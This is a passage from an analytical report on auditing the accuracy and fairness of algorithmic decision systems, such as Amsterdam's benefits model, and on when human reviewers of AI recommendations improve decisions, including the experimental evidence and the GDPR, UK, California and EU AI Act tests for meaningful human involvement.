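Comparing two groups takes more cases. The false-positive rate is the share of people flagged among those whom the model should have left alone. Suppose that it is 10 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women. A standard formula gives the number of people the auditor needs in each group:

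*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent if there is no real gap. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size. All 680 must be people the model should not flag, because only they can be wrongly flagged.

Lighthouse Reports found that women in Amsterdam's pilot were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the rate for men was 10 per cent, the rate for women would have been 12.2 per cent, and detecting that difference takes about 3,200 people per group. The pilot had nearly 1,600 applications in total, just about enough to detect a larger gap if women and men applied in equal numbers.

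Small groups are even harder to audit. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants and has the 15 per cent rate, the auditor needs about 4,300 applicants in total, 430 of them from the group. She can save effort by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ in one fact, such as nationality, and comparing their scores. This shows whether that fact changes the score and requires no access to the code, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong about real people.

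### People whose outcome nobody learns

To count a system's errors, someone has to find out which decisions were wrong, and the decision itself often prevents this. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. An employer doesn't see how well rejected candidates would have done the job.

In the benefits example, the city investigates the applications that the model flags and pays most of the others. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 applications and investigators find nothing wrong with 60 of them. The other 900 might include 5 applications with a problem, or 50. The false-positive rate is similar in both cases, at 6.3 per cent and 6.6 per cent. But the model catches 89 per cent of the problem applications if it missed 5, and only 44 per cent if it missed 50.

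The reliabilist can answer that the city should investigate a random sample of the applications it would otherwise have paid. That would work, but the city would have to visit the homes of people it has no evidence against. To run the same test, a bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default, and a hospital could hardly transplant scarce kidneys into patients it considers too ill just to learn their outcomes. Inspecting a system doesn't supply the missing outcomes either, and human decision-makers leave the same gap, so this objection limits what anyone can know about a system. An organisation that publishes a single accuracy figure should therefore explain whose outcomes it left out.

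### When the population or the model changes

A test measures how one version of a system performs on one population. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A benefits model trained when the economy is strong may do worse in a recession, when people with different work histories apply.

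A model's track record may no longer apply once the model changes. Inspection has the same weakness, because an engineer who has examined last year's model knows little about this year's if the company has retrained it. One remedy is to approve a model for particular uses, as regulators do with drugs, and repeat the tests whenever something changes, but repeated testing takes time. If a city can establish the truth in 25 cases a week, it needs 12 weeks to collect 300, so no version of a model that the supplier updates every month would be in use long enough to build even that short a record. The city would have to slow the updates or rely on tests by the supplier, whose test cases may not resemble the city's applicants.

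### From the average to one person

A system can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation. The model flags 24 of them, along with 97 of the 970 others, a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. It is right about 897 applications, so the supplier can advertise an accuracy of almost 90 per cent, although a model that never flagged anyone would be 97 per cent accurate. Yet 97 of the model's 121 flags, or 80 per cent, are wrong.

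The city can easily correct this mistake by publishing the share of flags that turn out to be right, which matters more to a flagged applicant, and breaking it down by age or family situation. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient differs from the people in a drug trial. But each finer group contains fewer cases, so the figures quickly become useless, as the rule of three shows, and nobody can compile a track record for one applicant with her particular history.

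The applicant may not want a statistic. Müller observes that people who ask "why?" about a decision are usually looking for reasons that justify it, and not only for its causes. If the model is right about most people, that might justify the city's choice of model, but it is no reason to think this applicant's file deserves investigation. It also doesn't help her discover that the city has recorded the wrong address.

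A reliabilist might say that she needs her data and the main reasons for the flag, but not the model's internals. This reply is fair and close to what Zerilli and colleagues propose. A reliabilist who gives it also concedes that people need more than a track record, since someone has to find out which facts mattered in this case.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment.

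Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem, because the test records come from the same hospitals. The asthma patients in those records also survived, so the prediction would look right. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

A reliabilist would say that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care without testing it for that purpose. That is right, but someone still has to notice that the two questions have different answers. A doctor could do so without seeing inside the network by comparing the scores of patients with and without asthma, but only if she thought of asthma. With a readable model, she could look through all the factors and see that one of them pointed the wrong way.

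The same difficulty affects labels that officials produce. Zerilli and colleagues accept that if a tool rates African Americans as more likely to reoffend, it has probably learned from past discriminatory policing. If the police arrest members of one group more readily and the tool's makers count new arrests as reoffending, the tool will seem accurate. Agreement with Amsterdam's labels likewise shows only that the model reproduces the judgement of past investigators. To check that judgement, an auditor has to read old case files, because error rates and the model's code are not enough.

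### Seeing is not the same as knowing

Critics of reliabilism can be too optimistic about what inspection would achieve. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) write that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, and that insight creates the knowledge people need to govern it and hold it to account. They argue that this often fails in practice because people may be unable to understand the information or act on it. They borrow a distinction between soft accountability, where an organisation has to answer for what it did, and hard accountability, where others can punish it or demand compensation, and publishing a model's code guarantees neither.

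*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) builds on this criticism, warning that information about a model can give people a false sense of power if they don't understand it, and that organisations can use disclosure to shift responsibility onto users. For example, a hospital might give a patient 40 pages about a diagnostic tool and later say it had informed her of the risks.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of inside it, at the people and institutions around the software. The abstract of *Seeing without knowing* calls transparency an inadequate way to understand and govern algorithms, but these points support only the weaker conclusion that inspection is not enough by itself. Inspection can still reveal something that a test on past records would miss, as the pneumonia case shows.

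The criticism applies equally to track records, since publishing an error rate changes nothing unless somebody can act on it.

### What two citizens' juries chose

Van der Veer and colleagues studied what members of the public would choose if they could not have both accuracy and explanations. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers selected 36 jurors, 18 per city, from 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted by secret ballot on which of three systems an organisation should choose for each use.

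| Scenario | System A: less accurate than human experts, full explanation | System B: as accurate as experts, partial explanation | System C: more accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, jurors argued that accuracy saves lives and that a transplant patient mainly needs to know that a kidney is available. They saw less need for accuracy in recruitment, where there may be no single best candidate, and thought an explanation could help applicants do better next time. The criminal justice scenario divided them most. Some doubted that AI could judge anything as complex as the risk of reoffending, while others hoped it would remove individual officers' prejudices.

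Some jurors still valued explanations despite the support for accuracy. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 called it very or fairly important for the individual to receive one, compared with 26 in criminal justice. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation should differ between fields, and that a universal entitlement to explanations might go against people's preferences.

The votes are reasonable evidence that informed people want different things in different settings, but weaker evidence about medicine. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. Jurors might have voted differently on recruitment if they had heard from someone an algorithm had rejected.

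The results also depend heavily on the question. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians weren't asked what they would give up for it. Nor were participants in the more recent workshops in Geneva.

The organisers told jurors how accurate each system was and chose the figures to make the options clear. A real hospital has to establish those figures itself, which is difficult when outcomes are missing and populations change. Some jurors pointed out that because only patients who are well enough receive a kidney, there is little data on sicker people who might also have benefited. System C still received 33 of the 36 votes in that scenario.

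## What a reviewer needs to check a recommendation

A reviewer can learn from a track record how often a system is wrong, but her job is to work out which outputs are wrong. She can fail by accepting a wrong output, which is overreliance, or by overruling a right one. Overreliance gets most of the attention, but overruling right outputs can do more damage when a system is usually right.

### When review improves accuracy

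Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an application deserves investigation. The AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer overrules a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. As there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong output always produces the right one. The final decision is therefore correct if the AI was right and she left the output alone, or if the AI was wrong and she overruled it:

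accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Without review, accuracy would simply be *a*. Review adds (1 − *a*)*h* and takes away *af*, so it helps only if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the wrong outputs and overrules 5 per cent of the right ones, so that *h*/*f* is 10. If the AI is 90 per cent accurate, the odds are 9 and she raises accuracy to 90.5 per cent. If it is 98 per cent accurate, the odds are 49 and she lowers accuracy to 94.1 per cent, because in 1,000 cases she would correct 10 of the 20 errors and introduce 49 new ones.

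The reviewer is equally good at her job in both cases. At 99 per cent accuracy the required ratio is 99, so each improvement in the AI makes it harder for her to be useful.

A reviewer who sees nothing that separates right outputs from wrong ones overrules both equally often. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and she overrules a share *h* of its outputs, accuracy after review is *a* − *h*(2*a* − 1). This is below *a* whenever the AI does better than a coin toss, so in that case she does best by overruling nothing.

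Competence at the task is not enough either. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical medical tool that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and doctors who manage 80 per cent. If a doctor always substitutes her own yes-or-no diagnosis, and her mistakes are independent of the tool's, then *h* is 80 per cent and *f* is 20 per cent. The ratio is 4, below the 9 she needs, so to improve on the tool she has to know when to defer to it.

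### Unequal costs and doubtful cases

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. In dispensing medicines, as *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a missed error could mean that a patient gets the wrong pills. If correcting a wrong output prevents a harm *L* and overturning a right one causes a harm *K*, review helps when

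*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × *K*/*L*

If *L* is ten times *K*, the ratio required for the 98 per cent system is only 4.9, and the reviewer is worth having even though they lowered the system's accuracy.

The harm from a missed problem can also count against overruling a flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit applications, only 24 of the model's 121 flags were right, so the city would make fewer errors if it cleared every flagged application unread. It presumably doesn't want to do that, because it cares more about finding a problem than about sparing one applicant an investigation. If it considers a missed problem four times as bad as a needless investigation, the required ratio is almost exactly 1, so the reviewer has to do better than chance. That weighting is a political judgement, which the reviewer can't find in the applicant's file.

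An organisation can also send people only the doubtful cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a rule under which the system accepts cases above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one and refers the rest to a person. In the paper's simulations, widening the band between the cut-offs eventually brought very little further benefit.

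In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested referring an AI's low-confidence judgements to people. The AI checked 1,918 sentences written by the language model Gemini for factual accuracy and was right about 87.7 per cent of them. Paid online raters, deciding by majority vote, were right about 80.6 per cent. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when the raters' verdicts replaced the AI's on only the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The raters were right about 71.3 per cent of those sentences and the AI about 60.5 per cent. The AI was right about roughly 92 per cent of the rest.

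With referral, nobody checks the errors a system makes confidently. The figures from this experiment imply that more than half of the AI's errors were in sentences it did not refer.

### Sensitivity and threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating review as a problem in signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the AI's output. Wrong outputs look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some correct outputs look suspicious too, and some wrong ones don't. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her response threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before she overrules it.

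In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. Sensitivity is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer with *h* = 50 per cent and *f* = 5 per cent, *d*′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. If she becomes more cautious, *h* and *f* both fall and *d*′ stays the same.

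| How readily she overrules | *h* | *f* | 90% system becomes | 98% system becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 50% | 5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Cautiously | 30% | 1.5% | 91.6% | 97.1% |
| Hardly ever | 6% | 0.07% | 90.5% | 98.05% |

For the 98 per cent system, the last row shows the best result this reviewer can achieve with any threshold. She overrules about one output in 500 and gains 0.05 percentage points. A low override rate can therefore reflect good judgement as well as automation bias.

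A reviewer needs facts about the case, which can raise her sensitivity. To set the threshold, she also needs to know the system's track record and the consequences of each kind of mistake. If she doesn't know whether the system is right 90 or 98 per cent of the time, she can't choose between the rows of the table.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the reviewer should have caught. Gaube and colleagues add that clues to an error must be available, and that the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A city that adds more data to a crowded screen may make more clues available but harder to notice.

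### How well people and AI do together

Experiments suggest that reviewers often fall short of the required ratio. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, the combination had a gain of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

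People and AI together outperformed either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, where the AI was 73 per cent accurate on both. People's accuracy rose from 55 per cent alone to 69 per cent with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and from 81 to 90 per cent on pictures of birds. The odds that the AI was right were 2.7 in both tasks, so the reviewers needed an *h*/*f* of at least 2.7 in both, and evidently reached it only with the birds.

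These experiments mostly predate current language models. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work, and the experiments vary so much that the average predicts little about any particular office. Still, the pattern was the same even though the AI was much more capable.

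*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has data for estimating *h* and *f* directly. It reanalyses more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, news headlines and other subjects. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. In 21 per cent of cases the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and people kept their wrong answer in about two-thirds of those cases. In another 13 per cent the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their correct answer 80 per cent of the time.

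If people who agreed with the AI never changed their minds, as Berger and colleagues assume, *f* was about 18 per cent and *h* about 45 per cent. The ratio of *h* to *f* is then 2.5, below the 3.3 that a 77 per cent accurate system requires, and final accuracy comes to about 73 or 74 per cent. This rough calculation uses averages over ten very different datasets, but it suggests that automation bias is only part of the problem, because these people lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

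### Feature weights

For years, researchers hoped that explanations would give reviewers the sensitivity they lacked. The most common kind of explanation shows feature weights, which measure how much each fact in a file (as in Amsterdam's model) or each word in a text contributed to the score.

In an early experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent of the time when they saw an AI's answer with an explanation. But the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it will improve their results, including a meaningless explanation.

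They therefore ran an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a written argument. In every condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Both *h* and *f* fell, so the explanations mostly moved the threshold.

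*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on how people use a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. All four groups with a model saw the same predictions. Two of the 12 test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

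People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely when doing so would have helped. On the two odd apartments, they were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who didn't see the weights. The extra information seems to have distracted them from the unusual layout, which was already in the listing. When a note in the fourth experiment pointed out the layout, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

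This is consistent with the pneumonia case, in which a readable model would have exposed the mistake about asthma. In that case, someone was examining the whole model before it was used and had time to ask why a factor moved the prediction in the wrong direction. A reviewer is checking one file, usually with many more waiting.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations fail because they don't do this. On this view, an explanation need not describe how the AI reached its answer.

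Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI predicts whether there is a way through, and a person who sees only "yes" must either trust that answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of computer science problems whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

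The path the AI draws through the maze can confirm its answer but can't refute it. If the path crosses a wall, there may still be another way through, so the reviewer has to solve the maze herself. A slight change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. If the AI recommends the nearest of three exits and draws only the path to that one, she can't tell whether the others are closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that she would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

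An AI whose answers are easy to check can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible answers, the AI is right 10 per cent of the time, and a person is right 80 per cent of the time. If she can recognise a correct answer, she accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent. She never overrules a right answer, so *f* is zero and the only harm the AI can do is take up her time.

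Feature weights don't let a reviewer check a recommendation, because they describe how the system arrived at an output, and a system can arrive at a wrong output for plausible reasons. If a benefits reviewer learns that a change of address added most to a score of 0.61, she still doesn't know whether anything is wrong with the application. If the display showed the address on the form next to a different one in the city's records, she could check in seconds.

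To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the 24 where it did not, they could not credit the explanation with helping people and AI together do better than either alone. All five where it did showed such a gain. This split is suspiciously neat, given that Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already known. One of the five, a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, also appears in the table by Bansal and colleagues, who included Weld. They list it as showing no such gain because the AI was better than top players.

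Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues provided better evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), because they directly varied how hard it was to check the AI's output. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they saved people enough work. On this view, accepting an output unchecked is often a reasonable way to save effort, and an employer who wants people to check more often has to make checking easier or more worthwhile.

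The theory also implies that better design can't make every recommendation fully verifiable. For example, nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend within three years. A reviewer can check his criminal record for errors, but to judge the prediction itself she has to rely on how accurate the system's past predictions have been.

### Source evidence

Language models can quote the documents behind an answer, which is close to what Fok and Weld recommend. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a preregistered 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations again increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies they could spot. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), however, both explanations and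 sources could make people less willing to ask the model a follow-up question.

Jain and colleagues gave ten groups of about 72 raters different parts of the AI's output and looked at the 280 low-confidence sentences. Without help, raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 61.5 per cent when it was wrong. With search results and selected quotations, but no verdict from the AI, these figures rose to 79.3 and 64.0 per cent. The increase when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In this report's notation, *f* fell from about 29 to 21 per cent, *h* stayed at a little over 60 per cent, and *d*′ rose from about 0.85 to 1.2.

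Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86 per cent, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the researchers collected more ratings from raters who saw only the evidence and took majority votes on the referred sentences, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone.

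Evidence no longer helped the raters in a later round, when they had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working without it. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate, and an organisation will miss this if it tests its design only once.

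A legal experiment supports the same conclusion as the fact-checking. In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt, and a reviewer must check that the creditor's papers meet each requirement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an assistant which cited the relevant passages raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, to roughly 94 per cent, and cut the time per requirement by over 25 per cent. The answer was in the file, and with the citation the reviewer didn't have to search for it. Many decisions about people also depend at least partly on finding answers in a file, including whether a benefit applicant has supplied the right documents.

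### Confidence, similar cases and known weak spots

A confidence figure is useful if the system is right less often when it is less confident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can help people more if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time and always equally confident. Another is right only 85 per cent of the time, but it marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful, and half of those are wrong. If a reviewer decides the doubtful cases herself and gets 80 per cent of them right, she and the second system together are right 91 per cent of the time.

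People don't use confidence this well in practice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither confidence figures nor explanations made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this may only be because people accepted more answers from an AI that was better than they were. Jain and colleagues found that showing a verdict with a confidence figure led to overreliance, even though the AI's confidence was fairly accurate and the study used sentences chosen because that confidence was low. Using confidence to select which cases a person sees is more reliable.

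Wording also affects how much people rely on a recommendation. *Is That Clear?* cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Unless the expressed uncertainty coincides with the model's errors, it only makes reviewers more willing to overrule, so they reject more correct recommendations (*f*) as well as more wrong ones (*h*).

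There is less evidence on showing reviewers similar past cases. These could help if the reviewer notices that a supposedly similar applicant was in a different situation. In one image experiment in Fok and Weld's table, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone when they were shown such examples, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answers and confidence.

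Knowing a system's weak spots should help more, because the reviewer then knows where to look. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Similarly, a reviewer in Amsterdam who knew that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often could have checked those flags more closely, but she would still have needed something in each parent's file to tell the wrong flags from the right ones.

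A general warning that the system makes mistakes is much less useful to a reviewer. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of job candidates, people who received information about system errors checked somewhat more and felt better about their decisions, but they did not choose better candidates. Telling them that they were responsible for the decision had no effect on either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but the participants were laypeople doing a simulated medical task. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this evidence suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

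### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another way to make people think is to withhold the AI's answer at first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that do this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, had to request it, or had to wait for it. The three designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. In the third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who first made their own estimate corrected the model's mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments. This was possibly because they had noticed the apartment's odd layout before the model's weights could distract them.

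Results with language models are less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a 2025 comparison of three interventions. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not help people make better choices about when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after choosing badly.

Rewarding accuracy may not help either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and raised people's confidence by 46 points on a 100-point scale. Higher stakes reduced the extra confidence somewhat but did not protect accuracy. Money did help in the maze experiments, perhaps because anyone willing to make the effort can check a maze, whereas motivation helps little when people have no way to check.

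Figures from Berger and colleagues show that people who decide before seeing the AI's answer tend to keep their own, even when it is wrong. Berger and colleagues therefore propose that the first person should not settle disagreements with the AI. This person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

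In a simulation on the existing data, this procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because people often make the same mistakes as the AI and the second person then confirms them. Its overall accuracy was about equal to the AI's alone, by the same rough arithmetic as before. An organisation that has reviewers mainly to catch the AI's errors should hesitate before adopting this procedure.

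A more modest version has the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's output. This takes time on every file, and she will probably resent it on the easy ones. But it shows the organisation what she would have decided without the AI, and it may also help her keep up her skill.

### Testing the reviewer

These findings don't show whether a given city's own reviewers help. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to find out. An auditor can go through a checklist, asking for instance whether staff have been trained and whether there is a stop button, or can observe whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and overrule them correctly. The checklist takes little work, but a city could pass it even if its reviewers lower the system's accuracy.

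The second method means measuring *h* and *f*. The city could mix files with known answers into the normal workload, some with a wrong output from the AI and some with a right one. A hundred of each would be too few. If a reviewer overrules 50 of 100 wrong outputs and 5 of 100 right ones, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. She would clearly improve a system that is 90 per cent accurate if *f* were 2 per cent, but would make it worse if *f* were 11 per cent. To estimate *f* to within one percentage point, the city needs about 1,800 files on which the AI was right. It could pool the results of several reviewers, but would then learn only their average performance. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real errors, which the city may not know until someone has caught them.

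## When human review counts as meaningful

According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess someone's behaviour. The EU broadened this restriction in 1995 and again in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a benefit or an online loan.

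The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if it is meaningful, not a token review. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision.

Under the GDPR, and newer rules in the UK and California, meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from the special rules for automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight from organisations with high-risk systems, but gives them no exemption in return. Companies have more reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do when human involvement brings an exemption, because a reviewer in name only can let them avoid the safeguards.

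### What the reviewer must know, do and be free to decide

| | What the reviewer must know | What she must be able to do | Her freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limits, how to interpret its output, the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | Authority and support from the deployer |
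| EU GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | All the relevant data | Change the decision | Authority and competence to do so |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A, as the regulator's draft reads it | The system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; the data behind the decision | Influence the outcome before it takes effect | Discretion and authority to alter it |
| California's regulations | How to interpret and use the output; any other relevant information | Analyse both and decide | Authority to make or change the decision |

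The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D have permitted most automated decisions with significant effects if the organisation applies safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent provision for police and prosecutors, has the same wording.

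The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained how it interprets "meaningful" in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) applies the criteria in the table to every decision about a person (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Spot checks are not enough, because anyone whose case falls outside the sample gets an automated decision. People who only designed the system or entered the data don't count as involved either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did. In the draft's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, her involvement is meaningful.

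The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May and planned to finish it in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect until 2027.

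California's privacy regulator defines meaningful human review in its rules, which the state approved in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, the rules impose duties on businesses that let technology replace, or substantially replace, human decisions. A business avoids those duties only if its reviewer meets all the conditions in the table. The reviewer must look at other relevant information as well as the output, so an employee who sees only a score can't be meaningfully involved, however much authority she has.

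Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. No other law in the table comes as close to giving reviewers a track record. However, the instructions go to the deployer and may never reach the person checking files. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

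The right-hand column of the table is the weakest part of all these tests, because formal authority doesn't help a reviewer whose manager penalises her for clearing flags. The ICO's earlier guidance was that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, as summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

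None of the tests sets an accuracy standard. The reviewer in the earlier example who lowers a system's accuracy from 98 to 94.1 per cent could satisfy every row of the table. An employee who approves all the outputs unread would fail them, although her decisions would be right more often. Legislators can defend this, since a right to have a person consider one's case may be worth something even when it doesn't reduce errors. But meeting the legal test doesn't show that an organisation's reviewers prevent harm.

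### When the European rules apply

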